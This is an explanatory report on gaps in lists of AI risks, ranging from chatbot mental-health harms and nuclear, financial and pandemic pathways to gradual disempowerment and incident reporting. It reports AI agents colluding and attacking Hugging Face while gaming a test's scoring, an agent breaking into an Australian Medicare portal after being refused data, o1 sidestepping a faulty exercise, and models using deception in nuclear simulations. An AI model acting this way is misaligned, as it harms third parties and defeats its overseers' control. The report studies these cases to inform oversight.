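| An assassin who sends a bomb into a ministry inside a cleaning robot | In 2020, according to the *New York Times*, Israeli agents killed an Iranian nuclear scientist with a remote-controlled gun that used AI to correct its aim |

This is a good record. Each of the four events falls under one of the report's headings, and the first three happened much as the report described. For the fourth, the report described an attacker adapting an ordinary commercial robot, but the real attacker was a state using a purpose-built weapon. The timing was less accurate, since the hacking campaign and the Arup fraud came after the report's five-year period had ended.

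The report was weaker on how common each misuse would be. It correctly anticipated fabricated video, but its scenario was about state leaders, and the surrender video, which fit that scenario, fooled very few people. Most early victims were women whom somebody wanted to humiliate. When the company Deeptrace counted deepfake videos online in 2019, it found that 96% were nonconsensual pornography.

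Scoring like this can easily be too generous, because anyone who already knows what happened can usually find a sentence in a long report that resembles it, and because the table leaves out threats that have not materialised. In a stricter test, people would list the worst misuses of AI between 2018 and 2023 before looking at the report, then check how many it contained.

Brundage and colleagues deliberately excluded unintended harm from their report, so even a high score for the report would not show that people had foreseen AI accidents.

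### Chatbots and mental health

Unintended harm to chatbot users' mental health became prominent in 2025. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Psychiatrists and journalists also described users whose delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots that agreed with them.

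In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures do not show that the chatbot caused or worsened anyone's condition, because many people in a crisis would have used it anyway.

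Earlier lists included the category. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) warned that people who treat a language model as human may rely on it too much or use it unsafely. Since its first version in 2024, the Repository has had a heading for overreliance, which Slattery and colleagues define to include emotional dependence on AI systems and inappropriate relationships with them. Another heading covers harmful content that gives advice or encourages action.

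People had also described most of the pathway, but in separate places. In 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that brief contact with his simple chatbot, ELIZA, could produce delusional thinking in ordinary people. In a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. The same year, Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five leading AI assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear. Together, these warnings describe a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a vulnerable person's false belief.

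A company could have read the broad frameworks and still not known to test for this. After reading about "overreliance", it might have added a warning label or limited how long people can chat, but not thought to check how a model replies when a user claims to have uncovered a conspiracy. Østergaard's editorial was more useful, but it covered a single danger, and the Repository excludes such papers.

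OpenAI's own account suggests that it misjudged the scale. In April 2025, it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company acknowledged that its pre-release checks had included no specific test for flattery. It had also been slow to recognise how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. When hundreds of millions of people use a product, even a rare reaction to it can hurt many of them.

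Psychology research suggests one reason why people might neglect this kind of harm. Slovic and colleagues asked people how often various things kill Americans. People overestimated dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated unspectacular ones that "claim one victim at a time", such as diabetes. They thought homicide killed more people than diabetes, when diabetes killed about twice as many. People asked to list AI catastrophes are likely to name pandemics and blackouts, so somebody has to ask them separately about harm that affects individuals one at a time.

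### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). The test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

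Lawmakers and regulators had named these categories of risk a year earlier. The EU's code of practice lists both cyberattacks and loss of control. California's law is even closer to what happened, because it refers to cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human intervention. However, the known damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

Parts of the pathway were familiar too. Researchers had long known about "reward hacking", in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. OpenAI had seen a small example in 2024. According to its system card for the model o1, a hacking exercise was faulty, and the model got its answer through the computer running the test instead of the target it had been given. The new elements in 2026 were hundreds of agents working together and a victim that had no part in the exercise.

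The Repository suggests two reasons why a developer working from published lists might not have expected this. First, few frameworks consider several AI systems acting together. Second, Slattery and colleagues found that 62% of the risks they classified arise after a system's release and only 13% before it, and they warned that too much attention to risks after release could hide threats from development itself. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when developers are supposed to discover dangers safely.

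People inside AI companies may have discussed something very similar before this event. But the isolation failed in OpenAI's test, so if anyone did describe the pathway, that did not lead to safeguards that worked.

### Estimating how many risks nobody has named

All these comparisons depend on waiting for something to go wrong. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals they cannot see, can be used to estimate what a list leaves out before anything happens. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks.

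Suppose two panels search separately for AI risks. The first names 40, the second names 30, and 20 risks appear on both lists. The second panel found 20 of the first panel's 40, so it seems to find about half of the risks that exist. If its 30 risks are half of the total, the total is 60. As a formula,

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ risks on both = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60.

Together the panels have named 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different risks, so about 10 remain unseen. Even if every assumption behind this estimate holds, the margin of error with numbers this small is about 10 in either direction, so there could be anywhere from almost none to about 20 unseen risks.

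The main assumptions are that the panels search independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. In practice, panel members read the same papers and watch the same news, and some risks are much more obvious than others. The two lists therefore overlap more than they would if the assumptions held, which makes the formula's estimate of how many risks remain to be found too low.

Imagine that there are really 75 risks, of which 25 are obvious and 50 are obscure:

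| | Obvious risks | Obscure risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really exist | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| First panel finds | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Second panel finds | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Both find | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The panels report the same 40, 30 and 20 as before, and the formula again gives 60. But they have named only 50 of 75 risks, so 25 are missing, not the 10 that the formula implies. If there were another hundred risks that neither panel had the concepts to imagine, the lists and the estimate would not change.

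The frameworks in the Repository probably have this problem, because they cover its subdomains unevenly. Suppose two average frameworks each cover eight subdomains and share four. The formula would estimate a total of (8 × 8) ÷ 4 = 16, but the Repository already contains 24.

The method can also overestimate the total. If one panel consists of biologists and the other of computer scientists, they may name very different risks, and the small overlap will inflate the estimate. The same happens if both panels name a risk in different words and nobody notices. A careful organiser would recruit two panels with a similar mix of expertise, keep them apart, and have somebody else decide which entries match. Even then, shared reading and news are hard to avoid, so it is sensible to treat the 10 as a minimum.

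More basically, capture-recapture counts risks and ignores how bad they are. Suppose each of the 50 named risks accounts for 100 expected deaths, or 5,000 altogether. If the 10 unseen risks also account for 100 each, they add 1,000, and the combined list has a harm coverage of 83%. If one of them instead accounts for 5,000, harm coverage falls to 46%. The two panels would report 10 missing risks in both cases.

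## Do the omissions matter? How AI adds to risks in other areas

A list of AI risks can omit a very large one because it does not look like an AI risk. Nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises were dangers long before modern AI, and each has its own specialists. If AI makes one of them even slightly more likely, the extra harm can exceed that of a danger AI creates by itself. For example, if a disaster would kill 10 million people and AI raises its probability from 10% to 11%, that adds 100,000 expected deaths. A disaster that only AI could cause, with a 1% chance of killing 1 million people, adds 10,000.

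### Why first lists leave these risks out

People who compile lists of AI risks usually start by asking what the AI can do. This approach suits the dangers that AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on, such as cyberattacks, because a company can give a model a hacking exercise and see whether it succeeds. But testing the model alone can't show whether a central bank relies on it too heavily, because that depends mostly on the bank.

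Chin (2025) finds in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that people often neglect second-order effects, such as the political instability that could follow if automation put millions of people out of work. An AI company might reasonably consider that instability outside its area.

Specialists in other fields also overlook some risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which drew on workshops with over 300 people, describes how differently these specialists think about AI. Economic policymakers may focus on productivity, national security officials on military advantage, and biosecurity experts on whether AI makes misuse easier. Specialists in two fields can therefore both miss a risk that involves the two. For example, a nuclear planner may regard a faulty language model as a software problem, while a software engineer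 may regard missile warnings as a military one.

Some AI researchers suspect that the usual lists leave out a lot. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a 2019 survey that asked researchers how likely they considered five AI catastrophe scenarios, with "other" as a sixth option. The median answer for "other" was 20%. Those who explained what they meant mentioned automated systems that fail when they interact, and unintended effects of automating infrastructure. The researchers gave "other" more weight than most of the students in the fault-tree experiment did, but their median confidence in their estimates was only 2 out of 7.

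### Five ways AI can add to a danger

| What AI does | Example |
|---|---|
| Causes the harm itself | A system that runs a chemical plant opens the wrong valve |
| Makes an existing danger cheaper or faster | A fraudster sends a million personal messages instead of a hundred |
| Weakens a safeguard or an institution | Safety inspectors approve AI-written reports without visiting the site |
| Creates dependence that makes a failure worse | A hospital's software stops, and no one remembers how to work without it |
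| Speeds up another technology with its own hazards | Researchers develop a new weapon in two years instead of ten |

AI can contribute to the same danger in several of these ways at once, and the effects can multiply. The Federation of American Scientists uses a standard formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is who might cause harm and what they can do, vulnerability is the weak points they could exploit, and consequence is the damage that results. AI may increase all three. If risk is the product of the three and AI raises each by 20%, risk rises by about 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). An expert on attackers, an engineer and an emergency planner could each report a modest increase in their own area without any of them noticing the total. Multiplying the three is a simplification, because attackers look for weak points and so the three numbers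 affect one another.

AI can also reduce each number, for instance by helping engineers find weak points first, so the net effect is the figure that matters.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

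They did not ask whether an AI system would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. They also did not estimate probabilities, because they doubted that such numbers would help policymakers. They examined three dangers that people already consider possible causes of extinction:

| Scenario | What stands in the way | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and spread out for the world's 12,000 or so warheads to kill them all, even with fallout and nuclear winter | No plausible route to extinction |
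| Engineered pandemic | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000, and AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves | Could not rule it out |
| Deliberate overheating of the planet | Somebody would have to produce a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases without anyone stopping them | A true extinction threat |

In all three cases, an AI system would need to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and be able to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. Vermeer's team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of these four were missing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that AI would still have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown, but the article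 also cited recent agents that had acted maliciously on their own.

The study's result on overheating is less alarming as evidence of AI risk than it looks, because the gases are dangerous whoever makes them. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report, RAND considered it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in producing the overheating.

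Critics think RAND was too reassuring. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI system that had already taken control of the world could order some people to kill the others, and would have no deadline. This is a fair objection to treating the three scenarios as the only routes to extinction. RAND's study is more informative about whether AI could wipe people out starting from today's society than about what could happen after people had lost control.

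RAND's extinction threshold causes a bigger problem for a list of high-impact risks. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would not count as extinction, so RAND's reassuring result for nuclear weapons could hold even if AI makes such a war more likely. Vermeer also says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but smaller catastrophes could.

### Present-day AI as a risk factor

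In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) asked how the AI of their day might make existing dangers worse, without assuming that it would become much more capable. They used the philosopher Toby Ord's concept of a risk factor, which includes anything that leaves people less able to respond to an existential catastrophe. For Ord, existential catastrophes include anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, so a permanent global dictatorship would count even if people survived. A war between great powers is a common example of a risk factor, because it might push countries to use or develop terrible weapons.

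Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram that links AI to its effects on society, and those effects to known sources of catastrophe. One chain begins with the software that chooses what people see on social media. The software is working as its owners intended when it promotes angry posts, because those posts keep people online. Voters become more hostile to the other side, their representatives stop compromising, and a bill to prepare for pandemics fails.

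The diagram links AI's effects on relations between states to five of six sources of catastrophe, mainly through arms races and war. It links AI's effects on relations between states and their citizens to only one, a lasting repressive regime, through surveillance. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively conclude that rivalry between states deserves more research, but they call such comparisons speculative. They counted links without estimating how strong each one was, and a single strong link can matter more than five weak ones. They also chose not to weigh AI's benefits. The diagram is useful for deciding where to look for risks, but it cannot show how much AI has increased the total risk.

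### Nuclear decisions

RAND described three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately include AI in its decision-making. Disinformation might persuade leaders they had to strike, through either false messages about an enemy or manipulated sensor data. Or an AI system might gain control of weapons without permission, if safeguards were weak. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that an AI arms race could increase tension between nuclear states and make a first strike more likely.

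For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne placed GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated nuclear crises that ran for more than 300 turns. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that the models used deception and that all of them readily crossed nuclear thresholds. It also describes a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China, and that small changes to the scenario could significantly affect the models' answers.

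It is hard to know how far these results apply outside the simulation, because a model may respond to a fictional war as if it were a game, and a president would not have to follow its advice. The experiments are good evidence against letting these models make nuclear decisions, but they provide less evidence about the routine uses of AI that an army is likely to adopt first, such as summarising reports.

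### One pathway, step by step

Chin's terms can describe an invented example of such a dull use. The hazard is a model that sometimes misreads intelligence, the event is a false warning that seems to have been confirmed, and the consequence is nuclear war.

| Step | What an AI specialist might miss | What a nuclear specialist might miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An intelligence office starts using a general-purpose model to summarise reports. It has no connection to any weapon. | Summarising is not on the list of dangerous abilities to test | Safety reviews cover warning and launch systems, not office software |
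| 2. After a year of good summaries, staff rarely read the original reports. | The developer tested the model when users still checked its work | Official procedures still count the staff as a human check |
| 3. A military planning office adopts the same model. In a crisis, it misreads a rival's exercise as preparation for an attack, and both offices pass this on. | Commanders treat two matching reports as confirmation | Both reports come from one model |
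| 4. The president has a few minutes to respond and puts bombers on alert. | A human who makes the final decision may have no time to check anything | Nothing: this is familiar |
| 5. The rival sees the bombers and prepares its own missiles. | The harm does not end with a wrong summary | Nothing: this is familiar too |

The nuclear specialist understands the end of the pathway and the AI specialist understands the model, but both could miss the second step. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains power as its user stops questioning it. A finding before release that no single answer can do much harm may therefore not hold later. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that such small losses of human control may go unnoticed until people have given up their authority.

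The third step does the most damage. Suppose each office wrongly reports an imminent attack in 1 crisis out of 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together in 1 crisis out of 10,000. If half of each office's errors come from the shared model, this will happen in about 1 crisis out of 200, 50 times as often. Neither office has become less accurate, so reviewing either one on its own would not reveal the problem.

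A specialist from each field, working on this table together, could find the problem in an afternoon by asking where the two reports come from. The offices could also fix it cheaply by using different models or keeping some staff who read the originals.

### Biological risks

First lists usually include the use of AI to help create a dangerous pathogen. In this case, AI would speed up another technology and make an existing danger easier to create. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a system that helps a researcher analyse biological data may also lower barriers to harmful experiments. Chin wrote in September 2025 that there had been no credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons. However, a model could be dangerous without inventing anything if it helped more people use what is already known. It is difficult to work out how much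 a model helps, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

Lists are more likely to miss AI's effect on how people respond to a disease. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that recommendation software helped spread false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines, and that controlling a pandemic depends on public trust. A small loss of trust can turn a shrinking outbreak into a growing one. Suppose each infected person would pass a disease to three others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine protects everyone who takes it. If 70% of people are vaccinated, each case leads to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new cases, and the outbreak shrinks. If false claims reduce vaccination to 60%, each case leads to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 new cases, and the outbreak grows.

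This could happen with a natural disease, so a company that tested its model only for help with weapons would never find it. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how many people refused a vaccine because of recommendation software. Rumours about vaccines are much older than social media, and many of those people might have refused anyway.

### Financial stability

Even a sound bank will collapse if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. AI could make such a panic easier to start by producing convincing false reports about a bank, and automated trading could spread it faster than regulators can respond.

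Dependence on a shared model creates a less obvious danger, as it did for the two military offices. Suppose ten banks each use AI to manage their investments, and each system has a 1% chance per year of a serious error that makes it sell everything it can. The chance of all ten selling in the same year is practically zero if the systems are independent, but 1% if they all use the same model and the error affects them equally.

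The evidence for a catastrophe of this kind is thin. The flash crash of 2010 involved trading algorithms from many companies, but the market recovered much of its loss the same day. Martin describes a worse case in which hackers attack a country's financial system with a virus that spreads through AI models used across banking, health care and defence, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money. This scenario is illustrative, and Martin scored the likelihood and severity of his scenarios by intuition. Real banks also hold different investments, and exchanges can suspend trading. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty considerably by finding out which banks rely on which models.

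### Concentration of political power

Rulers have always depended on other people to watch and control the population, and those people can refuse. AI can recognise faces and analyse voices, which lets a government follow far more people with far fewer staff. It could also make a repressive government harder to remove, because opponents would struggle to organise without being seen. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen consider a stable regime of this kind an existential catastrophe in itself.

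They cite research by Steven Feldstein, who found that AI surveillance was spreading faster and to more kinds of countries than experts had commonly understood. He found it in both advanced democracies and closed autocracies. Private companies contribute too. By 2021, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 US police and fire departments.

This evidence is several years old and covers only the spread of the technology, so it does not show that any government has become harder to remove. Martin judged that a totalitarian takeover of most of humanity would be severe but is not very plausible, since totalitarian states are rare and a modest increase in authoritarian rule seems more likely. The Delphi panel was more worried and gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but it was rating a much broader category. Surveillance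 could help end democracy in a country without making a permanent world dictatorship likely.

### The gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe in which no AI system has to attack or deceive anyone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy.
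2. These systems also serve people because they need them. A government that relies on taxes from workers, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content.
3. AI may become a cheaper and better substitute for people in almost every role, which would weaken both kinds of influence.
4. Losses in one area make the others worse. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use their money to influence laws and public opinion.
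5. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, with no way to get it back.

Competition pushes managers to hand decisions to AI, as in Critch and Russell's story of fully automated companies. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and another reason to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the first, people might remain rich, through welfare payments or shares in companies, but have little say in how the economy develops. In the second, which is worse, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities.

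The economic figures do not yet show this happening. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the share of US national income that pays for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Governments can watch whether it falls. People could also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete directly with independent AI agents. If these teams outcompete people working alone but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still appear to be doing it.

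Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or influence would probably protest, organise and vote for restrictions, and such conflicts have often changed how societies used new technology. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, replying that people would have to resist through governments and public debate, which AI would be weakening at the same time. That would make resistance harder, but it might still succeed.

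The last step of the argument therefore has the weakest support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A country that depends on AI to run its railways meets neither condition if its voters can still change how the railways work.

A list could easily leave this risk out even if it had a heading for "loss of control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that researchers disagree about what the term means, and notes that Kulveit and colleagues do not explicitly use it for their scenario. A developer who tests whether a model resists being switched off would not learn whether a society could still manage without that model.

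### If AI is everywhere, is everything an AI risk?

One objection is that companies and governments use AI for so many things that it will play some part in almost any future disaster. If a river floods a town whose council used a chatbot to write its emergency plan, somebody could call the flood an AI risk. A list that included every such case would be too broad to be useful.

The best reply is to ask how much the risk would fall if the AI contribution were removed. As a formula,

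AI's share of the risk = (risk with AI − risk without AI) ÷ risk with AI.

Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Danger | Yearly chance with AI | Yearly chance without AI | Fall in chance | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.9% | 0.1 points | 10% |
| An equally deadly attack that only AI could carry out | 0.01% | 0% | 0.01 points | 100% |
| The town's flood | 2% | 2% | None | 0% |

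The flood can come off the list. In the other two rows, removing AI's contribution to nuclear war would prevent ten times as many expected deaths as removing its contribution to the attack, even though AI accounts for only a tenth of the risk of nuclear war and all of the risk of the attack. First lists go wrong partly because they go by AI's share, which makes the attack look like an AI risk and nuclear war look like a problem for another field. People who decide what to work on should instead compare how much expected harm would fall if AI's contribution were removed.

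The test also removes some items found in published work on AI risk. RAND found that powerful greenhouse gases could cause extinction but could not say what AI would add, so on that evidence taking AI away would change very little. Vermeer writes that "we humans don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention that training one language model produced 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year, so that model contributed negligibly to climate catastrophe. The energy use of the whole industry is a separate and much larger question.

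Nobody can observe the world without AI, and the answer depends on what would replace it. In the nuclear example, giving the two offices separate models would cut the chance of a false confirmation by about 98%. If both offices instead relied on briefings from one senior analyst, that chance might hardly fall. The test therefore works best when it compares a particular use of AI with a particular alternative. Removing all AI at once would also remove its benefits, such as better detection of cyberattacks, and could make some dangers worse.

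The shares of risk attributed to different causes can also add up to more than 100%. If a war requires both a false warning from AI and a tense rivalry between two countries, removing either would prevent it, so each accounts for the whole risk. This would make it hard for a court to divide the blame, but it lets a government choose whichever cause is easier to remove.

On this test, AI's share of the risk of gradual disempowerment is 100%, because without AI there would be no substitute for human workers and the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could not begin. But whether the risk deserves much attention depends on how likely people are to fail to stop it, and Kulveit and Jedlička offer arguments about that but no measurements.

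## Resilience, early warning or caution: acting on unlisted risks

A government can remove AI's contribution to a danger only if it knows what that contribution is. It doesn't know this for an unlisted risk, but it still has to decide what to spend and what to allow. Some people would focus on helping society recover from harm, whatever the cause. Others want to catch small failures before large ones follow, or to slow AI down until safety research catches up. Most would do some of each, but a government has limited money to divide among them.

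### Recovering from harm without knowing its cause

In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1988) distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear and learning from them. He favoured anticipation where people could predict a danger and knew what to do about it. In other cases he mostly preferred resilience, because a society that spends heavily on dangers that never arrive has fewer resources to deal with those that do.

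He also objected to "trial without error", the demand that new things be shown to be safe before anyone tries them. New technologies prevent harm as well as cause it, and people often learn which a technology does by using it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience central to their proposals. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt. They also propose placing many defences outside the AI model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether it comes from an advertiser or a fraudster, but an email provider can block suspicious messages whoever wrote them. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make everyone depend on those companies, so one failure could do more damage.

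Measures like these do not require anyone to know the cause of a disaster. A hospital with its own generator and water tank can keep treating patients whether a hacker, a storm or a faulty update cut off the supply. Limits on access work in a similar way. An AI system that can read a water company's records but cannot send commands to its pumps can't stop the pumps, even if a criminal takes control of the system. Trained emergency staff are also useful in most disasters.

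In the ministry's example, making the attack on the power grid impossible would prevent 1,000 of the 12,000 expected deaths. If stores of water, fuel and medicine instead reduced deaths by 20% in every pathway except the pathogen attack, they would prevent 1,600 deaths, even though the ministry had never thought of most of those pathways.

Backups can fail too. A water company's reserve system is useless against a faulty update if it runs on the same AI model as the main system, and a water tank does nothing against a pathogen. Relying on resilience also means accepting that some people will be hurt before everyone else learns from the failure, which is much harder to defend when the first failure could kill 300,000 people.

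### Choosing a policy that does acceptably in many futures

A ministry normally compares policies by estimating how likely each future is and choosing the policy with the best average result. That is difficult when nobody agrees on the probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed an alternative called robust decision-making. Analysts test a proposed policy in many simulated futures and look for those in which it does badly. They then change the policy and test it again until it does acceptably in most of the futures.

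One common measure is regret, which here means the extra deaths under a policy compared with the best available policy for that future. These invented figures show the deaths under three policies that cost the same:

| Policy | Attack on the grid | Faulty update to the shared model | Water fails for a week, cause unknown | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the grid | 5,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 | 270,000 |
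| Test updates more thoroughly | 50,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| Store supplies and train staff to run services by hand | 20,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |

Storing supplies is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it does almost as well as the best policy in the other two. The ministry can then work out when another policy would be better. Even if it ignored the third future, strengthening the grid would save more lives on average than storing supplies only if the attack were more than 16 times as likely as the faulty update. Officials who disagree about the exact probabilities may still agree that the ratio is below 16.

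Somebody has to think of the futures, so this method can also produce an incomplete list. The problem is smaller when a future describes an effect without specifying its cause, as the third one does.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also from RAND, similarly argues that a good AI strategy must be robust to shocks, able to respond to unanticipated events, and flexible enough to pursue different goals as circumstances change. It considers the last two especially important because AI may develop faster than governments expect, which could leave even a sensible fixed investment out of date.

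### What aviation learned from a near miss

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

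Since 1976, the US space agency NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others who notice mistakes or near misses. NASA removes the names and publishes reports in a database that any airline can search. Pilots can be honest in their reports partly because NASA doesn't regulate them. The aviation regulator also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days.

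Such a system can find risks that nobody has listed, because people report what happened instead of choosing from a list of known dangers. But it works only if a small failure happens before the large one, somebody notices the small one, and the report reaches people who can act on it. A recent case in Australia shows how much time AI companies and governments can lose in this process.

### The Medicare portal

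In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the agent asked for data, was refused, and then got into an old web portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

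Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave to parliament. The dates are in Australian time, so the break-in falls on 19 June instead of the usually reported 18 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
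| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI noticed anything. It found the incident only because the July attack on Hugging Face had led it to search the records of billions of test and training runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Services Australia had evidently not noticed the break-in in almost three months.

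OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but had since learned that sharing partial information was better. The email went to a public address for reporting security flaws, where it waited almost 36 hours. That would be a long time if attackers knew about the same flaw. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news story, quotes a minister's claim that AI has shortened the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

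Faster detection seems possible. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this allowed the company to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. This is OpenAI's own account of a single incident, so it doesn't show how often the monitoring works.

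OpenAI is also still finding old cases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025. By the October hearing, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had done things their users did not intend. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic told the hearing that it had checked hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian websites.

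### Requiring companies to report

In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare case. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to say immediately when their models go rogue. The recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is weaker, as it says the government should "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time. The government has not yet decided how long companies will have to report.

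The plan partly resembles aviation's approach in that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. But the government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI model. If a report could become evidence in a prosecution, lawyers may advise a company to say as little as possible, so the protection needs to be clear before reporting begins.

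The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings. Other agencies with old web portals would learn more from the findings. United's 1974 warning had the same shortcoming, since it reached only United's pilots.

Companies could also let outsiders look for incidents directly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They would check safety practices and report incidents, including those during training. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have shortened the 29 days, but could have shortened the first 54 days only by looking at the right records.

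### When nobody can undo the harm

The case for caution starts from a limit that resilience and early warning share, which is that people have to survive the first large failure in order to learn from it. The argument runs as follows:

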